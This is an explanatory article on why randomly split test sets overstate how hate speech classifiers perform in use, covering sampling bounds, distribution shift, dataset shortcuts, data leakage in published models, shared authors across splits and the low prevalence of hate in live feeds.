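# Why Randomly Held-Out Test Sets Overstate Future Performance: The Case of Hate Speech Detection

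## What a held-out test score measures

A text classifier is a program that assigns each piece of text to one of a fixed list of categories, as a spam filter does with email. Developers usually build one by supervised learning. People read a collection of texts and give each one a label, the category it belongs to, and a learning algorithm adjusts the model's parameters until its predictions match most of those labels. The texts used in this step are the training data. A large model can memorise them, so a high score on the training data is poor evidence of how the model will do on other texts. Developers therefore keep some labelled texts out of training and score the finished model on those. These are the test data, or held-out data, and developers commonly pick them with a random split, which divides one dataset into training and test parts by chance.

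Hate speech detection applies this method to online posts and comments. Yin and Zubiaga (2021), in *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*, define hate speech as speech that attacks people, or promotes hatred of them, because of a real or perceived part of their identity, such as ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation. Offensive language is broader and also includes plain rudeness and swearing. Much of the difficulty is in telling the two apart. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, give the examples of people quoting rap lyrics and teenagers shouting slurs over video games, which they consider offensive but not always hate speech. They asked crowd workers to label tweets as hateful, offensive but not hateful, or neither. The survey *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (2026)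 still lists this three-class scheme among the field's taxonomies.

Davidson and colleagues began with a list of terms from Hatebase, an online lexicon of words and phrases that internet users had identified as hate speech. They searched Twitter for those terms, downloaded the timelines of the 33,458 users they found (85.4 million tweets), and randomly sampled about 25,000 tweets that contained a listed term. At least three workers labelled each tweet, and the majority decided its final label. *Deep Learning for Hate Speech Detection* (2022) reports that the dataset contains 1,430 hateful tweets (5.8%), 19,190 offensive ones (77.4%) and 4,163 that are neither (16.8%).

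Companies now act on test scores for moderation systems. Meta (2026) announced in March that it would deploy more advanced AI for content enforcement across its apps once it consistently performed better than the company's current methods. By November, Meta was citing tests in which the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and found 10% more violations. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that employees had told the Guardian the systems missed nuance, particularly in languages other than English. Both accounts could be accurate if the posts in the tests differ from those the employees had in mind.

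### Error on a distribution

To say exactly what a test score measures, one needs a name for the source of the posts. Let P be a probability distribution over pairs (x, y), where x is a post and y is its correct label. The error of a classifier f on P is the probability that f mislabels a post drawn from P:

R_P(f) = Pr( f(x) ≠ y ), with (x, y) drawn from P

Nobody can compute this number, because nobody has every post that P could produce. Developers can compute the error on n test posts:

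R_test(f) = (number of test posts that f mislabels) / n

Accuracy is one minus the error in each case.

A held-out test score is a good estimate of a model's performance on new posts under the i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) assumption, which is that all posts are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, P. If the posts in a dataset are drawn this way, then after a random split the test posts are still independent draws from P, and they are independent of the training posts.

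For the Davidson data, P includes only tweets that contain a Hatebase term, come from users found through a Hatebase search, and date from the years before the collection, with labels decided by a majority of the particular workers who annotated them. Splitting the dataset at random makes the test part resemble the training part, but it doesn't affect how closely either resembles the posts that a moderation system will process next year.

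In principle, researchers could draw a new training set and a new test set from P for every evaluation. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) describes the shortcut they took instead, which was to draw each set once and have everyone use the same pair. Later researchers could train a new model on the same training data, test it on the same test data, and compare its score directly with earlier ones. Fast progress followed, notably in image recognition, and the fixed random split became the normal meaning of "test set".

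### Hoeffding's inequality

How far can R_test(f) stray from R_P(f) by bad luck in the draw? Wassily Hoeffding proved a bound in 1963 that answers this for any finite number of examples. Fix a classifier f. On each test post it is either wrong (1) or right (0), so the n results are independent draws of a variable that lies between 0 and 1, and R_test(f) is their average. For any margin ε, Hoeffding's inequality then gives

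Pr( |R_test(f) − R_P(f)| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

The factor of 2 covers the two directions in which the estimate can miss. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) obtains this form by bounding each direction separately and adding the two probabilities. To turn the inequality into a margin of error, set the right-hand side equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solve for ε, as *PAC Bayesian Performance Guarantees for Deep (Stochastic) Networks in Medical Imaging* (2021) does:

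ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

For a test set of 2,000 posts and δ = 0.05, ln(40) is about 3.69, dividing by 4,000 gives 0.00092, and the square root is 0.0304. With 95% confidence, the measured accuracy is within about 3 points of the true accuracy on P, so a classifier that scores 90% on the test set has a true accuracy on P of roughly 87% to 93%. The confidence refers to the draw of the test set, meaning that at least 95% of possible draws of 2,000 posts would give a measured accuracy that close to the true accuracy.

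The margin in the formula depends only on n and δ, not on the size of the model or the subject of the texts. Because n is under a square root, halving the margin takes four times as many posts. A margin of 1 point at the same confidence takes about 18,400. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives roughly 15,000 using the one-sided form of the inequality and 10,000 using the normal approximation. Hoeffding's margin is a worst case. For a classifier whose true accuracy is 90%, the normal approximation gives a 95% margin of about 1.3 points with 2,000 posts.

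### Conditions for the guarantee

The bound requires independent examples. A dataset may contain several posts by one author, or copies and near-copies of one post, and 2,000 such posts carry less information than 2,000 unrelated ones. A random split does not fix this, and it places related posts in both the training and test sets.

The bound also assumes that nobody used the test set to choose the classifier. The short proof in *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) fixes f before drawing the test data. If a team instead tries 100 models and reports the one with the lowest test error, that error will tend to be too low, because the model did best partly by luck on these particular posts. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the understatement is sometimes substantial. If the team settled on all 100 models before seeing any test result, the margin of error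 grows only modestly. The margin that holds for k models at once is √(ln(2k/δ)/(2n)), which for 100 models and 2,000 posts is 4.6 points instead of 3. When each new model depends on the test scores of earlier ones, the guarantee is much weaker. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), a simple strategy of this kind can produce a bias on the order of √(k/n), compared with √(log(k)/n) for models chosen independently of the test data.

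In practice, reusing test sets has done less harm than the worst case allows. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, cite a meta-analysis of more than a hundred machine learning competitions that found little sign of severe overfitting to the leaderboard. But they also found a reason for caution in simulations on four multi-task benchmarks for language models. The simulated developer submitted systems that chose at random between two existing models, then used the feedback to combine the submissions by majority vote. When the leaderboard revealed only new record scores, the final system took first place on the reused test data, but not on held-out data, in 48.5% of trials on average. When it revealed task-by-task scores for every submission that no earlier one had dominated, the figure was 95.2%. They leave open how often this problem arises in ordinary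 development.

In *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) reviewed 257 papers from 1981 to 2024 and found concerns about both conditions, along with the complaint that random splits can give optimistic estimates.

### Two parts of the gap

Now let Q be the distribution of the posts that the classifier will meet in use. Any difference between P and Q is a distribution shift, and R_Q(f) is the classifier's error after the shift. Its out-of-distribution performance is how well it does on Q. The amount by which the test score misjudges future error splits into two terms:

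R_Q(f) − R_test(f) = [ R_Q(f) − R_P(f) ] + [ R_P(f) − R_test(f) ]

The first bracket is the effect of the shift. The second is the sampling error, the only part that Hoeffding's inequality bounds. If a classifier has an error of 10% on its test set, 11% on P and 25% on Q, its test error is 15 points lower than its error on Q, with 14 points due to the shift and 1 to sampling. Raising the test set size n from 2,000 posts to 200,000 would cut Hoeffding's margin from 3 points to 0.3, but it would not reduce the 14 points, because the first bracket does not depend on n.

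An experiment on images suggests how large the first bracket can be even when researchers try to keep it at zero. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, rebuilt the test sets of two standard image recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using the same image sources and the original instructions to the labellers. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. Sampling error cannot explain the ImageNet drop, because with 10,000 new images even the 99.99% confidence interval is at most 2 points either way.

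"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" also considered whether years of tuning had fitted the models to the old test images. If so, the most recent models, which had been tuned the most, should have lost the most accuracy on the new test set, but they lost the least. Each point of accuracy gained on the old test set went with about 1.1 points on the new one, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. That leaves a difference between the two distributions as the main cause of the drop, even though the replication was designed to avoid one. Hate speech datasets differ from live posts in far more obvious ways.

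### Covariate, label and concept shift

A joint distribution over posts x and labels y factors as P(x)·P(y|x) or as P(y)·P(x|y). Each standard kind of distribution shift holds one factor fixed and changes the other. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives compact definitions.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of texts changes, so Q(x) ≠ P(x), but the right label for a given text stays the same, so Q(y|x) = P(y|x). With text, the usual cause is new topics. *A Survey of Text Classification Under Class Distribution Shift* (Costache, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of COVID-19, which journalists began to cover only after the outbreak of December 2019. Posts that blamed Chinese people for the virus appeared along with the new topic. Labellers in 2017 would also have judged such a post hateful, but a classifier trained on tweets from 2017 had no examples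 of its vocabulary.

Under label shift, also known as prior probability shift, the share of each class changes (Q(y) ≠ P(y)), but the distribution of texts within each class stays the same (Q(x|y) = P(x|y)). Suppose that 6% of the posts in a dataset are hateful, compared with 1% on some forum. If the forum's hateful posts read like the hateful posts in the dataset, and its harmless posts like the harmless ones, then moving the classifier to that forum is a pure label shift.

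Concept shift is a change in the correct label for the same text because meanings, norms or labelling rules differ (Q(y|x) ≠ P(y|x)). For example, Meta rewrote its hate speech rules on 7 January 2025. *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (Schneider, 2025) lists content that the old rules banned and the new rules allow, including comparisons of protected groups to filth or disease. Fortune (2025) reported that the new rules also allow users to call gay people mentally ill. If the label is "breaks the platform's rules", the correct label for a post comparing a protected group to filth changed from yes to no that day, but a classifier trained on the old decisions would still flag the post.

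Real shifts are seldom of a single type. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes that covariate shift and label shift are popular assumptions partly because they are easy to compute with, and that critics think neither is sufficient alone for common tasks. Some assumption is still necessary. *Dive into Deep Learning* illustrates this with a classifier for cats and dogs. If every label flipped while the pictures stayed the same, the change could not be detected from the unlabelled pictures.

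### Precision, recall and F1

Accuracy is a poor summary when one class is rare, so papers on hate speech usually report other scores. All of them come from a confusion table, which counts the posts by true label and by prediction. Here is an invented one for 1,000 posts:

| | Flagged as hateful | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Not hateful | 60 | 840 | 900 |
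| Total | 120 | 880 | 1,000 |

The prevalence, or share of posts that are hateful, is 10%. Accuracy is (60 + 840) / 1,000, or 90%. A program that never flags anything would also reach 90%, so accuracy alone is of little use here.

Precision, the share of flagged posts that are hateful, is 60/120, or 0.50. Recall, the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags, is 60/100, or 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.55 for the hateful class. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so flagging everything does not produce a high F1. The same calculation for the "not hateful" class gives 0.94. Macro F1 is the plain average over classes, here 0.74, which gives the rare and common classes equal weight. The program that never flags has an F1 of 0 on the hateful class and a macro F1 of only 0.47.

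These scores depend on a threshold. Most classifiers produce a number for each post, and the developer decides how high it must be to flag the post. Average precision doesn't require choosing a threshold. Posts are ranked from the highest number to the lowest, and average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold moves down the ranking. In practice, this is the average of the precision at each hateful post's position. If five posts rank in the order hateful, harmless, hateful, harmless, harmless, the precision is 1 at the first hateful post and 2/3 at the second, so the average precision is 0.83. On a large test set, a random ranking has an average precision close to the prevalence of hateful posts, which is 0.10 in the table above.

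An overall score can hide poor performance on one class. Davidson and colleagues reported an overall F1 of 0.90 for their best model, but its precision of 0.44 and recall of 0.61 on the hateful class give an F1 of only 0.51. With one class at 0.51, a plain average over the three classes could not exceed 0.84, so the overall figure must give more weight to the larger classes, and most of the tweets are labelled offensive. It is also unclear whether these scores come from held-out tweets, because the paper describes both a 10% sample kept back for evaluation and a final model trained on the entire dataset and then applied to each tweet in it.

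Sampling error is also larger for the rare class. Recall on hateful posts depends only on those posts, and a random sample of 2,000 tweets from the Davidson data would include about 115 of them. For 115 posts, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of nearly 13 points. The inequality does not apply directly to F1, because F1 is not an average over posts.

### Why a shift can also raise a score

The difference R_Q(f) − R_P(f) need not be positive. The classifier in the table correctly labels 60% of hateful posts and 93.3% of the others. Under a pure label shift, those two rates stay fixed and only their weights change. If the prevalence drops from 10% to 1%, accuracy rises from 90% to 93%, although precision falls. If the prevalence rises to 50%, accuracy drops to 77%. Covariate shift can also raise or lower accuracy, since the new texts may be easier or harder than the old. When Recht and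 colleagues kept only the easiest of their candidate images, the models matched their original ImageNet accuracy almost exactly.

Training on data from the target distribution does not always give the best results. Yin and Zubiaga describe a case where a model trained on one abusive-language dataset, AbuseEval, did better on the test data of another, HatEval, than a model trained on HatEval itself. The researchers who found this attributed it partly to AbuseEval's larger size and the quality of its labels.

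Held-out scores therefore don't have to overstate future performance, but in practice they usually do. The pattern is strong in hate speech detection, where Yin and Zubiaga judged existing results "severely overestimated" in their review. One reason to expect it is that the learning algorithm lowers error on a sample from P, and developers then keep the models that do best on more data from P. Both steps lower error on Q only to the extent that what works on P also works on Q.

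## How a random split rewards shortcuts and leaked information

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in one dataset but not in general. A model that relies on one can do well on P, the distribution behind the dataset, and badly on Q, the distribution of posts it meets in use. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and moons in the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, its accuracy dropped to the level of random guessing, because it had learned to use position instead of shape.

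A network could sort the training pictures correctly by at least three rules, using shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. These rules also work on any test picture with the same layout, so an ordinary held-out test cannot show which one the network has learned.

With text, the process usually starts when researchers collect posts in a way that links an incidental feature to the label, for example by searching for a topic that attracts sexist comments. After a random split, the feature is about as closely linked to the label in the test part as in the training part. The model learns to use the feature because doing so lowers its error on the training posts. The feature also gives mostly right answers on the test posts, which raises the score. The evaluation was done correctly, and the score is a good estimate of accuracy on P.

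### A toy case with two cues

Suppose that half of all posts are hateful and that every post contains two cues to its label. Cue A, perhaps a demeaning comparison, points to the right label 75% of the time in any collection of posts. Cue B, perhaps the topic, points to the right label 90% of the time in the dataset but only 50% of the time elsewhere. One model uses only cue A, and another uses only cue B.

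| | Accuracy on a random test split | Accuracy on posts from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Model using cue A | 75% | 75% |
| Model using cue B | 90% | 50% |

A developer who sees only the middle column will choose the model that uses cue B. With 2,000 test posts, Hoeffding's margin is about 3 points for each model, so a 15-point lead is far too large to be luck. A bigger test set would make the developer more confident in the wrong choice.

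Giving a single model both cues does not help. If the cues make errors independently, B is right and A is wrong in 0.90 × 0.25 = 22.5% of posts, while A is right and B is wrong in 0.75 × 0.10 = 7.5%. When they disagree, B is therefore right three times as often as A. The most accurate rule on the dataset always follows B, so A never changes a prediction, even though it is the only cue that works outside the dataset.

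If a share w of future posts comes from elsewhere and the rest resemble the dataset, the model using cue B has an accuracy of 90 − 40w percent. It is still the better model as long as w is below 0.375, because its accuracy is then above 75%. Testing on a random split amounts to assuming that w is zero.

This kind of failure is usually a covariate shift, since the posts change but their correct labels do not. Collecting more posts in the same way does not solve the problem, because cue B will be right 90% of the time in those posts too. Geirhos and colleagues note that even very large datasets usually contain many opportunities for shortcuts.

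### The Waseem and Hovy dataset

The best-documented case in hate speech detection is a set of tweets that Waseem and Hovy (2016) published with *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?* Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) called it by far the most frequently used dataset for detecting abusive language in *Detection of Abusive Language*. The Association for Computational Linguistics gave Waseem and Hovy's paper a Test-of-Time award this year (ACL, 2026).

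Waseem and Hovy first searched Twitter by hand for common slurs and terms used about religious, sexual, gender and ethnic minorities. In the results, they noted terms that often appeared in hateful tweets and a small number of prolific users. They then collected 136,052 tweets over two months, using 17 search terms, and labelled 16,914 of them: 3,383 as sexist, 1,972 as racist and 11,559 as neither. An outside annotator reviewed the labels. One of the search terms was "MKR", short for *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian cooking show whose female contestants attracted sexist tweets.

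Waseem and Hovy meant the search to bring in harmless tweets that used the same words as hateful ones, and to some extent it did. But they also pointed out a "sampling effect" in which many of the sexist tweets came from viewers of the cooking show and many of the racist ones were about Islam or Judaism. Their classifier worked from strings of up to four characters. The string "kat", apparently from a contestant's name, was among those that counted most towards sexism, and many of those that counted most towards racism were fragments of "Islam" and "Muslim".

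### Topic words as shortcuts

Wiegand and colleagues became suspicious of the dataset because the scores on it were too good. They ran one simple classifier, FastText, on six datasets of abusive posts, merging labels such as "sexist" and "racist" into a single abusive class. They used tenfold cross-validation, a form of random splitting that divides a dataset at random into ten parts and uses each in turn as the test set. They also measured how much of the abuse was explicit, meaning the post contained a word from a lexicon of abusive words. Implicit abuse, such as a sarcastic remark or a stereotype in polite language, should be harder to detect.

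On five of the datasets, macro F1 was lower when a smaller share of the abusive posts was explicit. It ranged from 88.2% where 77% were explicit to 70.4% where 33% were. The Waseem and Hovy dataset was an exception. Only 44% of its abusive tweets were explicit, yet the classifier scored 80.5%, about 9 points higher than on a dataset where 51% were.

To find out why, they ranked words by pointwise mutual information, which compares how often posts containing a word are abusive with how often posts in general are:

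PMI(word, abusive) = log( Pr(abusive | word) / Pr(abusive) )

In another Twitter dataset, sampled almost at random, the ten highest-ranking words were all insults, slurs or swear words. In the Waseem and Hovy data, "commentator" ranked first, "football" third, "announcer" fourth and "sport" eighth. That dataset contained many tweets about whether women should be football commentators, a large share of them sexist, but few ordinary tweets about sport.

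They then ran the trained classifier on 500 new tweets, randomly sampled from those that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive, but the researchers read the tweets and judged that at most about 5% were. That means at most about 25 of the 350 flagged tweets were abusive, so the classifier's precision was at most about 7% and its accuracy at most about 35%. These figures show that the classifier treated the subject of sport as a sign of abuse, but they don't estimate its performance on Twitter as a whole, because every tweet in the sample contained at least one of the misleading words.

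Wiegand and colleagues also measured how much the words contributed to the test score. From the 100 words most correlated with abuse, they chose 25 that they thought had nothing to do with it and removed them from the data. Macro F1 fell from 80.5% to 74.7%. Removing the 17 search terms instead lowered it to 76.3%. These words made up about 0.2% of the vocabulary.

The drop alone shows only that the classifier used the 25 words, and it would also occur if those words were useful features. The test on new sports tweets shows that some of them are misleading elsewhere. The 74.7% is not a corrected estimate of future performance, because it still comes from a random split and the researchers expected to find more such words below the arbitrary cut-off of 100.

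Wiegand and colleagues blamed the way researchers sampled the posts. They found the strongest biases in datasets built around chosen topics, and weaker ones in datasets that began with a random sample and then added more abusive posts. But those datasets also came from different websites. To remove that difference, Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, applied both sampling strategies to one large dataset. They concluded that the source of the text can matter more than the strategy. This weakens the general claim about sampling but does not affect the result for the sports tweets.

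### Identity terms and dialect

Other datasets contain shortcuts of the same kind. In one that Wiegand and colleagues examined, "Hollywood" and "CBS" were among the words most predictive of abuse, because of the prejudice that Jews control the American media. Almost 80% of the 256 mentions of the word "Jew" in that dataset were in abusive posts. In a dataset of Facebook posts, even common Arabic first names were strongly correlated with abuse.

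Annotators introduce some quirks when they label the data. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, who found that markers of African American English correlated with toxicity labels in widely used datasets. Models trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in that dialect offensive as other tweets. When the researchers told annotators the likely dialect of a tweet, the annotators were significantly less likely to call it offensive. A random split cannot expose this bias because the same kind of annotator labelled the test posts, so a model that repeats the annotators' errors is scored as correct.

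A correlation in the dataset doesn't prove that a model relies on it. To test for reliance directly, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, had a language model remove a suspect feature from texts without changing their meaning, then checked whether the classifier's prediction changed. In a dataset for judging whether one sentence contradicts another, pairs with "always" or "every" in one sentence and "never" or "no" in the other had ten times the usual odds of being contradictions, but neither of the two models they tested relied on that pattern.

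On CivilComments, a large collection of online comments labelled as toxic or not, both models relied on the suspect features. The researchers found ten features that predicted the label, six of which contained identity terms. Rewriting the comments to remove the features changed both models' predictions. One of the models, BERT, averaged 92.6% accuracy on the benchmark's test set. But when Ravuru and Srivastava divided the comments into 16 groups by label and by the identity mentioned, its accuracy on the worst group was 59.0%.

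They then retrained BERT's last layer on data in which each feature appeared equally often with each label. Accuracy on the worst group rose to 71.8%, but average accuracy fell to 91.0%. Much as in the toy case, a developer who chose between the models by average accuracy would have kept the original, which relied more on identity terms.

### Test information in the training data

Leakage occurs when information about test examples reaches the model during training. It violates the independence that Hoeffding's inequality requires, so the score is not a sound estimate even of performance on P. Leakage differs from a shortcut in that its advantage would disappear on a fresh test set drawn from P after training, while a shortcut would still help.

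Leakage is common across the sciences. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collected reviews that had found leakage in 294 papers from 17 fields. By May 2024, the list on Princeton University's website *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* had grown to 648 papers from 30 fields.

*Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think* (Arango, Pérez and Poblete, 2019) re-examined the two models with the best published results on the Waseem and Hovy data, both with reported F1 scores of 93% or more. Arango and colleagues reproduced those scores, read the code, and found a leak in each model that was not apparent from its published description.

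Badjatiya and colleagues (2017) trained their model in two phases. They first trained a neural network to predict the labels of tweets, which also produced a vector, or list of numbers, for each word. They then discarded the rest of the network, represented each tweet by the average of its word vectors, and trained a set of decision trees on those averages. They included the test tweets in the first phase and held them out only in the second. If a word appeared only in one racist test tweet, for example, the network could adjust that word's vector to fit the label "racist" before the test began.

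Arango and colleagues reran the method, learning the word vectors only from the training tweets. Macro F1 fell from 93.1% to 73.1%, and F1 for sexist tweets from 89.3% to 60.9%.

In Agrawal and Awekar's study (2018), oversampling leaked test data into training. Developers often oversample rare classes, repeating their examples so that the model trains on them more often. Agrawal and Awekar included every hateful tweet three times before splitting the data, so copies of the same tweet could end up in both the training and test sets. When Arango and colleagues split the data first and oversampled only the training set, macro F1 fell from 94.5% to 79.6%.

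The appendix to their paper works out how often copies end up on both sides. If each copy has a 15% chance of going to the test part, the probability that a hateful tweet has copies in both parts is

3 × 0.15 × 0.85² + 3 × 0.15² × 0.85 ≈ 0.38

Arango and colleagues then imagine a trivial program that flags a test tweet only if the same tweet is in the training data. Assuming a recall of 38% on hateful tweets and equal numbers of hateful and other tweets, they calculate an average F1 of 66%.

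That calculation understates the leak. The 38% applies to a hateful tweet picked from the whole dataset, and about 61% of those (0.85³) have no copy in the test part at all. Recall concerns only the copies that are in the test part. For one of these, the program fails only if both other copies are in the test part too, so the chance that it succeeds is

1 − 0.15² ≈ 0.98

With a recall of 98% and no false alarms, the program's F1 is about 99% on both classes. A program that only looks up tweets in the training data would thus have beaten the neural network's 94.5%.

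The copied tweets may not account for all of the 15-point drop, however. Tripling the hateful tweets also raises their share of the test data, from about 32% to 59% in the copy of the dataset that Arango and colleagues used. The higher share alone tends to raise precision and F1 on those classes.

### The same authors in both parts

The corrected scores of 73.1% and 79.6% still come from random splits, which put tweets by the same people in both the training and test sets. This matters a great deal in this dataset because a few accounts wrote most of the hateful tweets. Wiegand and colleagues report that one account wrote 99% of the racist tweets and that two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist ones. Arango and colleagues attribute 96% of the racist tweets to one account and 44% of the sexist tweets to another, though elsewhere in their paper they give the figures as "more than 90%"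 and 40%. The two teams probably worked from different copies of the dataset, because Waseem and Hovy released only tweet identifiers and labels, and later researchers could download only the tweets that were still online, of which there were 14,949 by late 2018.

To show how such concentration affects a test score, Arango and colleagues describe a rule that classifies tweets by account alone. It labels every tweet from one account as racist, every tweet from another as sexist, and everything else as harmless. They report that its micro and macro F1 are both 87%. The user and class shares they give do produce 87% when classes are weighted by size, but the usual macro F1, which weights them equally, comes to about 84%. Either figure is higher than both corrected scores.

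A text classifier is not given account names, but it can learn an author's favourite subjects and turns of phrase. If one person wrote nearly all the examples of a class, these predict the class almost as well as the account name would. Arango and colleagues therefore split the data again so that no user appeared in both the training and test sets. The model of Badjatiya and colleagues fell to a macro F1 of 43.9%, and that of Agrawal and Awekar to 34.9%. A program that never flagged anything would have scored about 32% on the same test sets.

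These two numbers exaggerate the effect of separating users, because the earlier scores were for three classes instead of two and the new split also changed the class balance. In two of the three partitions that the researchers averaged over, hateful tweets made up about 27% of the training data but 59% and 66% of the test data. Recall, the share of hateful tweets that a model finds, is a safer measure because a change in prevalence alone does not affect it. With the leaks fixed, the two models found between 48% and 81% of the tweets in each hateful class. When the training and test data shared no users, they found 15% and 3.5% of the hateful tweets.

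Chaudhry and Lease (2020), in *You Are What You Tweet*, made a cleaner comparison by running tenfold cross-validation twice on each dataset, once splitting by tweet and once by user, with the same classes and metrics. They used the corrected version of Badjatiya and colleagues' model. Only 10,103 of the Waseem and Hovy tweets were still available, and just six of those were racist, so the task was to separate sexist tweets from the rest.

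| Dataset | Score | Split by tweet | Split by user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Macro F1 | 80.3% | 61.1% |
| Waseem and Hovy | F1, sexist tweets | 70.7% | 37.8% |
| Davidson and colleagues | Macro F1 | 69.9% | 68.8% |
| Davidson and colleagues | F1, hateful tweets | 33.6% | 31.0% |

Separating users between the training and test sets lowered macro F1 by 19 points on one dataset but by only about 1 point on the Davidson dataset. A random split of the Davidson data also places some users in both sets, but the 1,118 hateful tweets that Chaudhry and Lease could recover came from 566 users, or about two tweets each, so learning to recognise any one user would hardly affect the score. Shared users inflate a result when a few of them wrote a large share of the tweets in a class.

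Arango and colleagues tried to repair the dataset by keeping at most 250 tweets per user in each class and adding the hateful tweets from the Davidson data. With no users shared between the training and test sets, the two models then reached macro F1 scores of 78.4% and 75.8%, and they also did better on a separate dataset. But the repair may have introduced a new shortcut. Of the 2,920 hateful tweets in the combined data, 1,430 came from Davidson and colleagues, while all the harmless ones came from Waseem and Hovy. Any trait found only in the Davidson collection, such as the slurs used as search terms to collect it, would predict the hateful label perfectly, and separating users would not prevent this.

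*Early Linguistic Pattern of Anxiety from Social Media Using Interpretable Linguistic Features* (2026) notes that many studies of social media text still split their data by post, and that researchers do not consistently use different authors for the training and test sets.

Whether having the same authors in the training and test sets counts as leakage depends on what the score is meant to show. Kapoor and Narayanan treat dependence between training and test examples as leakage unless the claim concerns a distribution with the same dependence. A score from a split by tweet is misleading about performance on authors absent from the training data, though it may be reasonable evidence of performance on new tweets from the same accounts.

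Chaudhry and Lease argue that platforms should use an author's history, since people who have posted hate speech often do so again. They gave their model up to 20 recent tweets by the author of each tweet it had to classify. On the Waseem and Hovy data, this raised macro F1 from 80.3% to 87.6% when they split by tweet, but only from 61.1% to 63.6% when they split by user. Some of those recent tweets may have been written after the tweet being classified, and a live moderation system would not have them. Chaudhry and Lease advise supplying author history deliberately instead of letting the model pick it up from authors who happen to appear in both the training and test data. A platform could then justify testing on authors from the training data, as long as the test had the same mix of familiar and new accounts as its traffic.

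## Hate speech is far rarer in real feeds than in datasets

Hateful posts usually make up a far smaller share of a live feed than of a dataset, so even a classifier that uses no shortcuts and was trained on none of the test posts can do much worse in use than on its test set. A random split cannot reveal this drop, because it gives the test set about the same prevalence of hateful posts as the training set.

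### Why researchers search by keyword

If 0.7% of posts are hateful, 1,000 random posts will contain about seven hateful ones. Labelling is expensive, so researchers usually search for slurs or contentious topics and label a sample of the results. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (Rahman, Murthy and colleagues, 2021) compares the prevalence of hate speech in several datasets built this way. Hate speech made up 31% of the Waseem and Hovy data, 15% and 12% of two others, and 6% of the Davidson data, where most tweets are offensive but not hateful.

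A keyword search also misses any post that attacks a group without using a listed word. To find such posts, Rahman and colleagues trained several classifiers on five earlier datasets and ran them on a large random collection of tweets. They labelled a sample of the tweets that at least one classifier had scored above a threshold. About 14% of the labelled tweets were hateful, including some with no known hate word. A BERT classifier trained on this dataset found 65 of the 119 hateful test tweets that contained a hate word, but only 4 of the 15 that did not. Fifteen tweets are too few for a precise estimate, but the gap suggests that datasets limited to listed words leave out the harder cases.

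### Precision at low prevalence

A pure label shift changes a classifier's precision but not its recall or its false positive rate, the share of non-hateful posts that it flags. If π is the prevalence, r the recall and q the false positive rate, then

precision = πr / ( πr + (1 − π)q )

Suppose that a classifier has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. Here is what it does with 10,000 posts from a dataset and 10,000 from a live feed:

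| | Dataset | Live feed |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 23.5% | 0.7% |
| Hateful posts | 2,350 | 70 |
| Hateful posts flagged | 1,880 | 56 |
| Other posts flagged | 383 | 497 |
| Precision | 83% | 10% |
| F1, hateful class | 0.82 | 0.18 |

On the live feed, nine of every ten posts the classifier flags are not hateful, even though it is the same classifier in both columns and its accuracy rises from 91% to 95%. To reach 50% precision there with the same recall, it would need a false positive rate of about 0.56%, a ninth of its current rate.

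A developer who knows the real prevalence can put it into the formula, as *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems* (2018) recommends. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) describes a test of this method on a detector from another field. The detector's precision averaged 95.5% on two datasets where 100% and 82% of the examples were positive, but it was 18.3% on a third where 10.5% were positive. The formula predicted 17.7% from the detector's false positive rate and its recall on the third dataset.

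The formula may underestimate or overestimate performance on hate speech, because the shift is rarely a pure label shift. A keyword search brings in many harmless posts that contain slurs or insults, which classifiers easily flag by mistake. Most posts in a live feed contain neither, so the false positive rate could be well below 5%. But hateful posts without the usual keywords may lower recall. Researchers have to label random posts to find out what happens in practice.

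### HateDay

For *HATEDAY*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) started with all 375 million public tweets from a 24-hour period beginning on 21 September 2022, collected about ten minutes after posting. They removed retweets and drew 12 random samples of 20,000 tweets each, 240,000 in all. Eight samples covered one language each, and the other four covered countries whose users tweet mainly in English: Kenya, Nigeria, India and the United States.

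Three annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and the majority determined its final label. All three agreed on 93.4% of the tweets. On average, 0.7% of tweets were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India.

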